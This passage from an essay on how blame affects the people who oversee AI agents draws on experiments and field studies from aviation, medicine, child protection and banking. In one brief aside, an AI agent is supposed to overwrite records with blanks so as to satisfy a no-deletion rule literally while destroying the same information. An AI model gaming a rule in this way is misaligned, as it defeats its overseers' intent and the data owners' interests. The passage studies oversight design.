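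One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, cooling water drained away, and the operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that set off the accident.

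Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The official report also listed problems with training and with the feedback the aircraft gave its crew, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Elish connects this to the way regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only be counted as the pilot's failure.

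She also mentions a 2015 Tesla proposal in which the car would decide to change lanes but the driver would have to confirm each change with the turn signal. The approver's button has much the same function. The billing agent does nearly all the work, but clicking the button makes the approver responsible for the result.

Not every accident follows this pattern. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer instead of the technicians. Elish points out that the public heard about the case only after months of investigation, and that the technicians could not have seen the fault. She expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicised accident. An approver might therefore be blamed more in the first week after a database failure than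 in a careful inquiry a year later.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, and she writes about American perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Her cases can't show how common the pattern is, or whether people blame the machine less because an operator is present. Experiments can test the second question.

### When the person and the machine both make a mistake

Awad, Levine and six co-authors (2020) ran five studies about hypothetical cars with two drivers. The first driver steers, and the second watches and is supposed to step in when the first makes a mistake. In one type of story, the first driver is about to hit a pedestrian, the second does nothing, and the pedestrian dies. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it.

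When a human and a machine shared the car, the human's blame ratings were about 17 points higher than the machine's in the first two studies. A machine that was steering was blamed 11 points less when a human was watching it (57) than when another machine was (68), although it behaved identically in both cases, as one would expect from Elish's argument.

The gap between human and machine was much smaller in some later studies. It was about 11 points when the researchers presented the stories as newspaper articles, and under 3 points when they repeated this with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The gap was in the same direction every time, so the effect is probably real, but the approver has little reason to expect the general public to excuse the agent and condemn her.

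In the other type of story, the first driver is on a safe course and the second swerves into a pedestrian. The driver who made the mistake, whether human or machine, received about 60 points more blame than the other. So people do condemn a needless intervention when it kills someone. The approver risks little blame for needless refusals mostly because they seldom have an identifiable victim.

Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports that people blame an AI system more if they think it has a humanlike mind. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* adds that when participants saw the AI this way, they blamed the company less if they had to divide the blame between the parties, but not if they rated each party separately. Some of the apparent shift in blame in this research may therefore come from how the question is asked.

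### An override that nobody could have used

Many AI systems come with a manual mode or a stop button. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found that observers blame a person more for an AI's mistakes if she could in theory have taken control, even if she lacked the time or ability to do so (*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, 2024).

Dinerstein (2024), in *The Illusion of Control*, describes an experiment in which 136 Norwegians read a scenario set in 2035, where a fully autonomous car swerved into traffic and badly hurt two people. Half were told that the car also had a manual mode and the owner had chosen the autonomous one. This half condemned the owner more than the other half did, and held the manufacturer less liable. The results were similar for scenarios about a surgical robot that cut a healthy artery, an AI radiologist that missed a tumour and a stock-picking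 program that lost a widow's savings.

In another experiment, 454 Americans read about an autonomous car that injured a child. When the car had a manual mode, participants were more likely to think that the human had caused the accident and could have prevented it. Both beliefs were associated with more blame. Participants still blamed the human when told that the AI was less likely to err than a human driver.

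Even with the manual mode, participants in all of these scenarios held the manufacturer or the hospital more liable than the person. But if requests go through automatically after a minute and the approver can't read a log in that time, her halt button does little to prevent harm. Anyone who hears about it afterwards will probably still think she should have pressed it.

*In the loop, out of sync*, a conference abstract from 2026, suggests that observers also pay little attention to how much an overseer is supposed to do. It reports two experiments with 780 people in all. In the scenario, an AI system in a hospital gives a patient too low a priority, and the patient dies. In the first experiment, a nurse either had to authorise each of the system's decisions, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Participants blamed the nurse about equally in the first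 two cases and far less in the third. By analogy, someone who approves each of an AI agent's requests and someone who only watches its actions scroll past could expect about the same blame, although only the approver is sure to see each action before it happens.

The second experiment varied the quality of the system's design. In the good version, the system responded to the considerations that staff would find important, and at least one person understood its limits. When the design didn't meet this standard, participants blamed the IT staff and the hospital's board more, but they didn't blame the nurse any less. Observers seem to agree with Baum and colleagues that one person's responsibility need not reduce another's. An approver who proves that the engineer built a misleading log might therefore increase the blame on the engineer without reducing the blame on herself.

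### Mock jurors and the radiologist who overruled an alarm

The software company might give the approver a second AI system, a monitor that flags requests as risky. She would then have to decide whether to trust the flag. Radiologists already do this with software that marks suspicious scans.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in a hypothetical malpractice case about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. One of the five versions didn't mention AI, and the others varied whether the AI had found the problem and whether jurors learned how often it was wrong.

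The team's second experiment used the brain-bleed case again, with 282 new participants. The AI had correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood thinner that made the bleed worse. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it once before seeing the result and once after, and missed the bleed both times. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 jurors sided with the patient in the first version and 74 of 140 in the second.

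| Experiment | What jurors read about the missed brain bleed | Jurors siding with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No AI involved | 56% |
| 2025 | AI missed it too | 50% |
| 2025 | AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| 2025 | AI found it | nearly 75% |
| 2026 | AI found it, radiologist read the scan once | 75% |
| 2026 | AI found it, radiologist read the scan before and after | 53% |

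Jurors blamed radiologists more for overruling a correct alarm than for missing something when there was no alarm. They blamed radiologists slightly less when the AI had missed the same thing than when there was no AI, and considerably less if they knew that the AI was fallible. Bernstein says that information about the AI's errors also makes people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it, perhaps because many people assume that AI gets everything right.

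The second experiment is more encouraging for an overseer. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same in both versions, but a second reading reduced the share of jurors who blamed the radiologist by 22 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). Jurors evidently cared about how the radiologist had worked as well as the result. They may have rewarded the extra effort of a second look, or they may have thought that a radiologist who had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's was entitled to keep it. A version with both readings after the alarm would have distinguished between these explanations.

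The protection also doesn't depend on accuracy, since the radiologist missed the bleed twice. An approver who writes down her view of each request before she sees the monitor's flag would have a better defence even if her decisions were no better. Her decisions might also improve, because Cymek and Manzey's second checkers worked harder when they couldn't see the first checker's verdicts.

People don't always judge someone more favorably for following an AI system's advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants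 rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

Americans gave the doctor 5.45 for accepting a standard recommendation and 4.74 for rejecting one. For an unusual recommendation, the scores were statistically equivalent, at 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting. The two German groups showed the same pattern. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had also found it among 2,000 Americans surveyed with the same story. In the newer study, exclusion rules set in advance removed nearly half of the American participants, so the sample may be less representative than intended.

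On this evidence, ignoring AI advice counts against a person mainly when the advice agrees with normal practice. Blocking a suspicious deletion is normal practice, so an approver who allows one despite the monitor's flag goes against both the monitor and normal practice. Participants in the cancer study judged that combination most harshly.

The mock jurors answered online and alone, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that nobody knows how well such answers match real verdicts. A manager who works with the approver every day may also know much more about her and the request than a juror learns from a paragraph.

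### How responsible the overseer feels

Sole accountability is supposed to work by making the overseer feel that the result depends on her. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that working with AI strengthens this feeling. In four studies with 1,801 people, participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. One member was a person, and the other was either a person or an AI system. The story didn't show which member had caused the mistake.

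Participants gave the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was a person. They did so whether they were judging somebody else or imagining themselves as the employee. In the last study, they gave themselves 56 points alongside an AI and 45 alongside a person. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI as less free to act on its own, and that this accounted for the difference. The approver may therefore be less inclined to blame the agent than a cynic would expect. But the researchers didn't preregister the studies, and participants faced no consequences for accepting responsibility for an imaginary loan.

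In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 participants carry out a simulated oversight task. Participants watched ten videos from a delivery drone that flew itself until it ran into trouble, such as bad weather. They then had seven seconds to choose a rescue action. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system had greyed out any it classed as unsafe, leaving one, two, four or all six available, depending on the participant's group. Participants could also reject all the available actions. In the final video, every action led to a crash, and the researchers then asked participants how responsible they felt for it.

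People with a single selectable action felt much less responsible than everyone else. They also saw less connection between their actions and the crash, and felt they understood it less well. People with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. The single-action group made the best decisions in the first nine videos, as expected given that their only available action was the right one, but cutting the options from six to two did not measurably improve decisions.

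Nobody in any group could have prevented the final crash, but participants with two or more options still felt responsible for it because they had a choice. Observers make a similar mistake about a manual mode that the driver had no time to use. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit this by adding the kind of pseudo-options Sterz and colleagues describe. An overseer's report that she feels fully responsible therefore does not show that she can prevent harm.

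A company can also make the opposite mistake. If the approver's screen lets her do nothing useful except click "approve", the manager can still declare her responsible for any harm, but she will probably feel less responsible than the declaration assumes. Outsiders may blame her anyway. The single-action participants could formally refuse, although people in the experiment rejected all the actions in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, and observers might treat that formal right as they treat a manual mode. She would then be blamed as someone who had a choice, without feeling the responsibility that was supposed to make her careful. This is a guess about her motivation, though, because the experiment measured how responsible people felt and not whether they paid less attention.

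### Why obeying the flag can be the safest choice

The mock-juror results allow an estimate of how a flag would affect the approver's incentives. Suppose the monitor flags 90 per cent of harmful requests and 5 per cent of harmless ones. If 20 of the month's 1,000 requests are harmful, it flags 18 harmful requests and 49 harmless ones, 67 in total.

The approver is now penalised for a miss only if people find her at fault. If the jurors' verdicts are used as the probabilities, she is found at fault for 56 per cent of misses without a monitor, 75 per cent after she overrules a flag and 50 per cent when the monitor also missed the problem. With a penalty of 179 for being found at fault, her average penalty for a miss is 100 without a monitor, as in the earlier examples, about 134 if the monitor had flagged the request and about 89 if it hadn't. The table shows the risk above which she would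 refuse a request.

| Situation | A needless refusal costs her 5 | A needless refusal costs her 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Monitor flagged the request | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Monitor did not flag it | 5.3% | 0.6% |

The jurors' harsher reaction to an ignored alarm changes her threshold only modestly. The lack of any real penalty for refusing still affects it far more.

If she reads the log of a flagged request and correctly concludes that the risk is only 1 per cent, the company would want her to approve it. But if a needless refusal means a loss of 0.5 for her, she will refuse, because approving would mean an average loss of 1.3. Unless reading the log can lower her estimate of the risk below 0.4 per cent, it will never change her decision, so she may as well refuse without reading. The requests that the monitor passes have an average risk of 0.2 per cent. Approving one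 of those unread means an average loss of about 0.2 for her, compared with a loss of 1 from reading the log. She therefore follows the monitor in all 1,000 cases, and the company gets the same 2 misses and 49 needless refusals as it would from the monitor alone.

As in the earlier calculation, she would read if she bore the full loss of 5 from needless refusals. She would then read all 67 flagged requests, provided the log was enough to settle the matter.

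None of these experiments measured whether people who expected such blame followed an AI system more often, so any effect on overseers is inferred from what jurors think. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, makes that inference in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, arguing that radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI and that patients bear the cost of unnecessary follow-up tests. Awad and Levine speculate that drivers might learn to leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected so that the machine gets the blame. Radiologists' own reports are mixed. About a third of the 65 respondents in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* worried about their legal position when overriding AI, whereas those in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*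 soon became comfortable overriding it.

Bernstein's experiments also leave out the radiologist who obeys a false alarm, the case that matters most to the incentive to obey the AI's flag. In the stroke scenario, the radiologist would withhold the blood thinner from a patient who needed it, possibly leaving the patient disabled. If jurors condemned that decision as severely as a missed bleed, obeying the flag would no longer be the safe choice for the radiologist. It might still be safe for the approver, whose needless refusals mostly result in late invoices.

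## Field studies of professions with personal blame

Most participants in the experiments described so far risked an awkward conversation or a few dollars. Social workers, doctors, air traffic controllers and bankers can lose their careers or end up in court for failing to prevent harm. Their conduct shows how people respond to serious penalties, but it is harder to interpret than the experiments because nobody assigns blame at random, and other changes at the same time could explain the result.

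### Child protection after the Baby P case

In November 2008, the English public learned how 17-month-old Peter Connelly, whom newspapers called Baby P, had died in the London borough of Haringey. Officials there had been in contact with his family dozens of times. Within weeks, the children's secretary, Ed Balls, removed Sharon Shoesmith, Haringey's director of children's services, from her post, and the council dismissed her. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2011 that the process had been unfair, but by then social workers had seen that a missed case could lead to dismissal.

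A council that believes a child is suffering significant harm, or is likely to, can apply to a family court for a care order, which gives it parental responsibility and lets it decide where the child lives. Leaving an endangered child at home corresponds to a miss in AI oversight, and applying to take a child who would have been safe at home corresponds to a needless refusal, although it can do far more damage than a refusal that delays an invoice.

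In *Three weeks in November... three years on*, Guy, Blessington and Green (2012) counted the applications that reached Cafcass, the agency that represents children in English family courts.

| Year to March | Care applications | Applications per 10,000 children |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 6,323 | 5.8 |
| 2009 | 6,488 | 5.9 |
| 2010 | 8,832 | 8.0 |
| 2011 | 9,204 | 8.3 |
| 2012 | 10,218 | 9.2 |

The monthly figures look more dramatic, partly because they start from an unusually low point in June 2008. According to The Independent's *Sharp rise in care applications after death of Baby P*, councils made 367 applications that month, 592 in November, 716 in December and 739 the following March. Pink Tape's *The Baby P Effect* (2008), a post on a family lawyer's blog, says that higher court fees had apparently caused a dip. The research organisation NFER found that applications had begun to rise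 again between July and September, before the case became public. Comparing December with the previous December avoids most of this problem and still shows a large increase. The trade magazine Community Care reported 417 applications in December 2007 and 693 in December 2008, the latter slightly fewer than The Independent's figure.

If the fees did cause the dip, councils responded to both terms in the threshold formula within a single year, applying less often when applying became more expensive and more often when missing a case had worse consequences.

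Cafcass's chief executive, Anthony Douglas, offered two further explanations in Community Care. Referrals of children to councils had risen by 40 per cent in some areas, and councils may have been complying better with new court rules. The publicity could itself have caused the rise in referrals, if it made teachers and neighbours more likely to report their worries. Social workers might then have made more care applications because they heard about more children in danger, without becoming any stricter. Population growth doesn't explain the longer trend, which Cafcass attributed to "changes in thresholds or policy shifts", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Care applications up 70% since Baby P but major variations among councils*.

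### Needless or overdue?

A rise in care applications after a scandal looks like defensive practice. To test this, Cafcass asked children's guardians, the social workers who represent children in these cases, about applications from the same three weeks of November in 2008 and 2011.

| Guardians' view of the timing | November 2008 cases | November 2011 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Late | 43.9% | 28.8% |
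| Appropriate | 53.7% | 67.1% |
| Premature | 2.4% | 4.1% |

Hardly any guardians thought that councils had acted too soon, even three years into the increase. The share of applications they judged premature rose, but there were only two such answers in the first survey and ten in the second, too few to show a trend.

In 14.6 per cent of cases, guardians in the second survey also saw a possible alternative to court, such as a stronger child protection plan. If that share held for the whole year, about 1,500 of the 10,218 applications had an alternative. Councils were making about 3,900 more applications a year than in 2007–08. Even if all 1,500 were among these extra applications, guardians would have seen no alternative for over 60 per cent of the extra ones, so most of them look overdue.

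In the first survey, most guardians thought this happened because councils had finally acted on families already past the legal threshold, rather than because they had lowered the threshold. Of the children in that survey, 36.1 per cent had been continuously involved with children's services for more than five years. By 2011, the figure was 9.1 per cent. Councils seem to have reviewed old cases and changed their minds, whereas the insecure decision makers in Fox and Staw's experiment stuck with a failing policy. People may find it easier to learn from a disaster in another borough than from their own mistakes, and those who reviewed a case may not have been the ones who had failed to act on it.

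The guardians aren't neutral judges, because they are social workers themselves and the scandal may have changed their own idea of what counts as late. When Guy and colleagues asked why applications were still rising, 47.9 per cent of the written answers mentioned Baby Peter, and some guardians named greater risk aversion as the main cause. Only about a fifth of the guardians approached for the first survey replied, compared with more than four-fifths for the second. Guardians also judge whether an application was reasonable when the council made it, not whether the child was better off years later.

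Blame clearly changed decisions here and, on the best available evidence, mostly improved them. Similarly, if the approver has been approving requests too readily for months, a frightening incident at another company might bring her closer to the right level of caution.

### Defensive practice and the rulebook

The government asked Eileen Munro, a professor, to review child protection. Munro (2011), in *The Munro Review of Child Protection*, proposed a system centred on the child, with fewer rules and more professional judgement. Her earlier reports had described a system that had become defensive, and UK Human Rights Blog (2011) lists the causes she gave:

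- the strength of the public reaction when a child dies;
- a readiness to blame professional error without looking deeply into its causes;
- too much weight on performance indicators;
- a belief that rules could remove the uncertainty from the work.

Munro mostly described how social workers spent their time, whereas the Cafcass surveys asked about particular decisions. She recommended abolishing councils' fixed deadlines for completing assessments because they distorted practice. A social worker facing a deadline might, for example, finish the form instead of visiting the family again. The form is the part of the job an inspector can check afterwards, like the builder's punctuality in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example. A Department for Education report on child protection similarly links the belief that "some professional must be to blame" to a culture of complying with targets instead of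 asking whether families are getting effective help.

A council could have applied to court at the right time and still wasted much of its staff's attention on paperwork. But only two of the four listed causes concern blame, and scrapping the deadlines wouldn't change how newspapers react to a child's death.

Inspectors of factories and other businesses have a similar reason to rely on the rulebook. In *Going by the Book* (1982), Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan argued that an inspector who overlooks a violation may face public blame if an accident follows, while one who reports a harmless violation annoys only the firm. It is therefore safer for the inspector to enforce rules literally, even when they make little sense. She might cite a factory for a guard rail that is slightly too low and say nothing about a worse hazard that no rule mentions. Bardach and Kagan thought that firms treated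 this way become resentful, contest more citations, do only what the rules require and share less information. Inspectors then learn less about a site's real dangers and have to rely on the rulebook even more.

Their argument relies on cases and doesn't measure how inspectors who fear blame differ from those who don't. There is also a reasonable case for strict enforcement. A persistent manager can talk an inspector with discretion out of a citation, and outsiders can't easily tell whether she showed good judgement or gave in. Officials in Prendergast's and Leaver's models give in for this reason. Strict enforcement treats firms alike and gives each one a reason to fix problems before an inspection. A rule that looks pointless at one factory may also prevent a rare accident at another.

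Discretion can also burden the employee who receives it, who may have no rule to point to when something goes wrong. Social Work Action Network's *Critical observations on the Munro Review of Child Protection* argues that Munro's approach puts responsibility back on front-line workers without giving them more staff, time or support.

The approver could protect herself by refusing every deletion, a rule her manager could easily check. But an AI agent trained to finish its tasks might then overwrite the records with blanks, which would comply with the rule and destroy the same information. A literal rule guards only against the harms its wording anticipates, and an approver who has stopped thinking about the rule's purpose is less likely to notice when an action complies with it but still does harm.

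### Doctors whom some patients cannot sue

The child protection figures compare one period with another. The American military's health system allows a better comparison, because the law lets some of its patients sue for malpractice but not others. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) uses this difference to estimate how much the threat of a lawsuit changes treatment.

| | Treated at a military hospital | Treated at a civilian hospital |
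|---|---|---|
| Active-duty personnel | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family members and retirees | Can sue | Can sue |

Frakes and Gruber compared the gap between the two kinds of hospital for soldiers with the same gap for retirees. Soldiers are fitter than retirees and the hospitals also differ, so it would be misleading to compare only the two groups at military hospitals, or only soldiers at the two kinds of hospital.

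Suppose that treating a family member costs 10,000 dollars at a military hospital and 10,800 at a civilian one. Family members can sue in both places, so the right to sue doesn't explain the 800-dollar gap. If treating a soldier costs 9,500 dollars at the military hospital and 10,800 at the civilian one, the gap is 1,300 dollars. The additional 500 dollars is an estimate of how much the threat of a lawsuit adds to the cost of treatment.

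The data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, and the analysis concentrated on hospital inpatients, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the working paper. Frakes and Gruber also used the closure of several military hospitals, which forced soldiers to go to civilian ones. This makes the results less likely to reflect patients' own choice of hospital.

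Both methods gave similar results. Inpatient spending was about 5 per cent lower for patients who couldn't sue, and they had 22 per cent less diagnostic testing. As far as the data could show, they were no more likely to die or return to hospital. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence suggestive. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs* (2018), Gruber said that defensive medicine exists but has a limited effect on American health spending.

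Doctors who could be sued did more diagnostic testing, but their patients didn't measurably benefit. This complicates the hope that blame makes people more careful. A diagnostic test is the medical counterpart of reading the log. Such a check improves the outcome only if its result could change the decision, but it can help in a later lawsuit either way, as the radiologist's second reading did with the mock jurors. A company that rewarded its approver for the number of logs she opened might likewise get more checking without better decisions.

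Doctors don't pay for the tests they order, while the approver spends her own time and effort reading. The easiest way for her to check would be to ask the engineers for another report on the agent's request. Fear of blame might therefore increase her demands on other people much more than it increases her own reading.

The estimate assumes that, lawsuits aside, moving from a military to a civilian hospital would affect the care of soldiers and their families equally. That may not hold, because the hospitals differ in other ways. *Public and Private Options in Practice* (Frakes, Gruber and Justicz, 2023) found that childbirth care away from military bases used slightly more resources and had notably better outcomes. NBER adds that military doctors are more likely than other American doctors to have a fixed salary, and that their active-duty patients are unusually healthy. Patients who can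 sue may also bring their claim against the federal government, so it's unclear how threatened each doctor personally felt. And an employer can still question a doctor whose patients can't sue. The study therefore measures the effect of adding lawsuits to other kinds of accountability, and most of a doctor's decisions evidently stayed the same.

### Error reports in Danish and Dutch air traffic control

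Blame can also affect what people admit. Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers had good reason to hide losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* recounts that controllers feared sanctions, particularly if they were partly at fault, and that nobody learned from the events they hid. In 2000, the head of the controllers' association described the problem on national television, and Parliament then passed a law that took effect in August 2001.

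The law requires pilots, controllers and others to report safety problems, and failing to report is an offence. A controller who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline for what he reports, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. It is a crime for investigators to reveal his identity outside the agency. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller has immunity only if he reports it too, so staying silent is riskier than reporting.

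Controllers still answer for their work under this system. An investigator may interview them face to face, and their employer can retrain them or take them off duty if they are no longer competent, but not as a punishment. The law separates accountability from liability, which a company could also do for the approver, as suggested earlier. It now penalizes concealing a mistake instead of making one.

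According to Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider, received 980 reports in the first year of its new reporting system, up from 15 the year before. Reports of losses of separation rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, so controllers had probably reported almost nothing else under the old system. The new system covered many other events, including small deviations from procedure and equipment faults. The fairest comparison is therefore the rough tripling in reports of losses of separation, not the sixty-fivefold increase in the total.

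Immunity may not explain all of that increase either. According to ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to the United Nations' aviation agency, reporting had been voluntary before the reform made it compulsory. Naviair also ran a briefing campaign, let controllers report electronically and hired investigators who told them what happened to their reports. Reports from pilots rose much less, by more than 75 per cent. Because these changes were made together, nobody can say how much reporting would have risen if Denmark had made it compulsory but kept the penalties.

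Reports can triple even if controllers make no more mistakes than before. Suppose 50 losses of separation occurred in each year. If controllers reported 30 per cent of them before the law and 90 per cent afterwards, the count would rise from 15 to 45. It would rise by the same amount if losses had fallen from 100 to 50 and the share reported had risen from 15 to 90 per cent. The count alone therefore can't show whether flying became safer or more dangerous, but the extra reports gave investigators more to work with. According to ICAO's paper, many reports of aircraft that had nearly strayed onto a runway led the authorities and air traffic control providers to take action.

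Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over an incident in 1998, and an appeal court eventually found all three guilty but imposed no sentence. CANSO's *Safety Evolution Guide*, which describes the experience of the Dutch provider LVNL, says that controllers then reported only "comfortable" incidents and cooperated less with investigations. It lists 45 reported incidents caused by air traffic control in 2000, 36 in 2001, 26 in 2002, 27 in 2003 and 45 in 2004.

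LVNL (2024) writes that reports "tumbled" after convictions in 2002, and offers this as numerical evidence that prosecution damages reporting. The dates don't fit that account well. Reports had already fallen by a fifth in 2001, and they returned to their original level in 2004, two years before Dutch law began to protect people who report incidents. The prosecution could explain the earlier fall, since controllers were already facing it before the convictions. The recovery is harder to explain, and with so few incidents a year, some of the change could be chance.

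*From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* claims much broader support, saying that every system that has become confidential has seen a huge increase in reports. One of its examples is an article by Naviair's head of incident investigation, so the Danish case is part of that support and shouldn't be counted twice. Still, the Danish and Dutch experiences point the same way and fit the ordinary expectation that people are reluctant to incriminate themselves.

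An approver's near misses can stay hidden in the same way. Other people can count the requests she blocks, but she may be the only one who knows that she nearly approved a disastrous deletion because the agent's summary was misleading. Protected reporting would make this safer for her to admit.

### The Senior Managers Regime

Of these cases, British financial regulation comes closest to a deliberate test of naming one person. After the 2008 financial crisis and the LIBOR interest-rate rigging scandal, regulators struggled to hold anyone at the banks accountable. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes individual senior managers responsible for specific parts of a firm. It began with banks in March 2016, and according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*, it reached insurers in December 2018 and was due to cover other financial firms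 from December 2019.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, evaluated the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2020. Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) summarises the main findings: senior people took greater responsibility for their actions, and firms and the regulator found it easier to hold them to account. About 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour, as DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* also reports.

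That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered 120 firms, fewer than a tenth of those the authority regulates. The firms were also giving their own regulator their opinion of its rules, so some may have been reluctant to say that making senior managers accountable had achieved nothing.

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports that these managers described a real change in behaviour and more caution about risk, with less evidence of a change among other staff. One weakness of the survey is that the managers were describing themselves, and they are unlikely to volunteer that personal liability has made their decisions worse.

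The interview evidence is more mixed. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2024), some interviewees saw greater professionalism, more conscientious decisions and clearer records of how managers had reached them. Others described managers who avoided risk or felt they had to "lawyer up", with a "cover your back" attitude that could limit innovation. Both descriptions could fit the same manager, much as the accountable participants in the drug experiment thought harder but also delayed the decision. A manager may keep clear records to help her think or to protect herself legally. Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, concludes that the regime suits its purpose in principle but falls short in practice.

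DLA Piper also mentions less diverse recruitment among the regime's unintended consequences. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) credits the regime with a key role in raising standards but acknowledges the administrative cost and friction for firms.

None of these evaluations measured whether banks made better decisions. More caution might be an improvement after a crisis that excessive risk-taking helped to cause, or banks might now be turning down sound loans. The staggered start allowed a better test, because only banks were under the regime between 2016 and 2018 and evaluators could have compared changes at banks with changes at insurers over that period. The two industries differ in many ways, but this comparison would have been more informative than asking managers whether they had become more responsible.

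If behaviour did change, punishment may not have been the cause. According to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020), the authority regards the regime mainly as a supervisory tool and accepts that enforcement cases take a long time. A manager is therefore more likely to face a supervisor's questions about her area than a penalty.

The regime is built around named individuals, but it doesn't test sole accountability, because a bank's board remains collectively accountable. Bvalco's *Note on collective and individual accountability* quotes the authority's view that the two kinds of accountability can be complementary, and adds that it planned to seek further opinions on whether they reinforce each other.

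### Where blame helped and where it distorted decisions

Extra caution is useful when people have been too lenient. Guardians thought that many care applications were made late, and banks had taken excessive risks before 2008. Doctors whose patients couldn't sue, by contrast, showed no sign of testing too little. A company should therefore find out whether its approver is more often too lenient or too cautious before trying to make her more afraid of blame.

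In the first example of the approver, the manager's warning cut her misses from eight to three. At the later costs of 100 for a miss and 5 for a needless refusal, that saves the company 500. If she became more attentive, the company keeps all of that. If she merely became stricter, her 125 additional needless refusals cost it 625, leaving it 125 worse off. Even without better attention, the warning would have saved the company money if she had started out much too lenient, letting through many harmful requests that a slightly stricter approver would have caught.

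It also seems to matter who bears the burden of caution. A council that applies to take a child into care pays for court fees and staff time, and must look after the child if it succeeds, so councils had a reason not to apply for every child they worried about. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test pays nothing for it. With only two cases, this could be a coincidence, but it agrees with the economic models, in which the approver judged requests well only when she also lost something by refusing needlessly.

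The bankers differ from the social workers in how much control they have over their work. A senior manager can hire staff, change a procedure or close a risky line of business, so fear of blame can lead her to remove the danger itself. A social worker with too many families can't reduce her own caseload, so she can only apply to court more often or keep better records to defend herself. At the software company, the person most like a senior manager sets the agent's permissions and decides how many requests the approver must handle. The case for the banking regime therefore supports naming that person more than it supports naming the approver.

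Blame reduced the flow of information most where an organisation relied on people to report their own mistakes. Banks can inspect a loan decision years later, and a court sees every care application, but an air traffic controller may be the only person who knows how close two aircraft came. Denmark kept the duty to explain mistakes but removed most of the penalty, which suggests that a company can hold an approver accountable and still get honest reports from them.

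In child protection and banking, the new blame also followed a disaster that everyone in the profession had heard about. People learned from the disaster what could go wrong, and it led to reviews, new rules and public attention as well as fear. An approver whose agent has never failed has only been warned that she will be blamed if it does. She might respond much less than the social workers did, or just as strongly but with a poorer idea of which requests to worry about.

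## What is known from people who oversee AI at work

The social workers, doctors and bankers in these field studies answered for their own decisions, not for those of an AI system. There is much less evidence about people who oversee AI at work. It consists mainly of a thorough investigation of one death, two small sets of interviews and some usage figures from a company that makes a coding agent. The investigation shows in detail how one overseer missed a danger, but not how often others do. The interviewees described what they expect to answer for, which may not match how they behave. The usage figures show what many people did, but not why they did it or whether they were right.

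### The safety driver in Tempe

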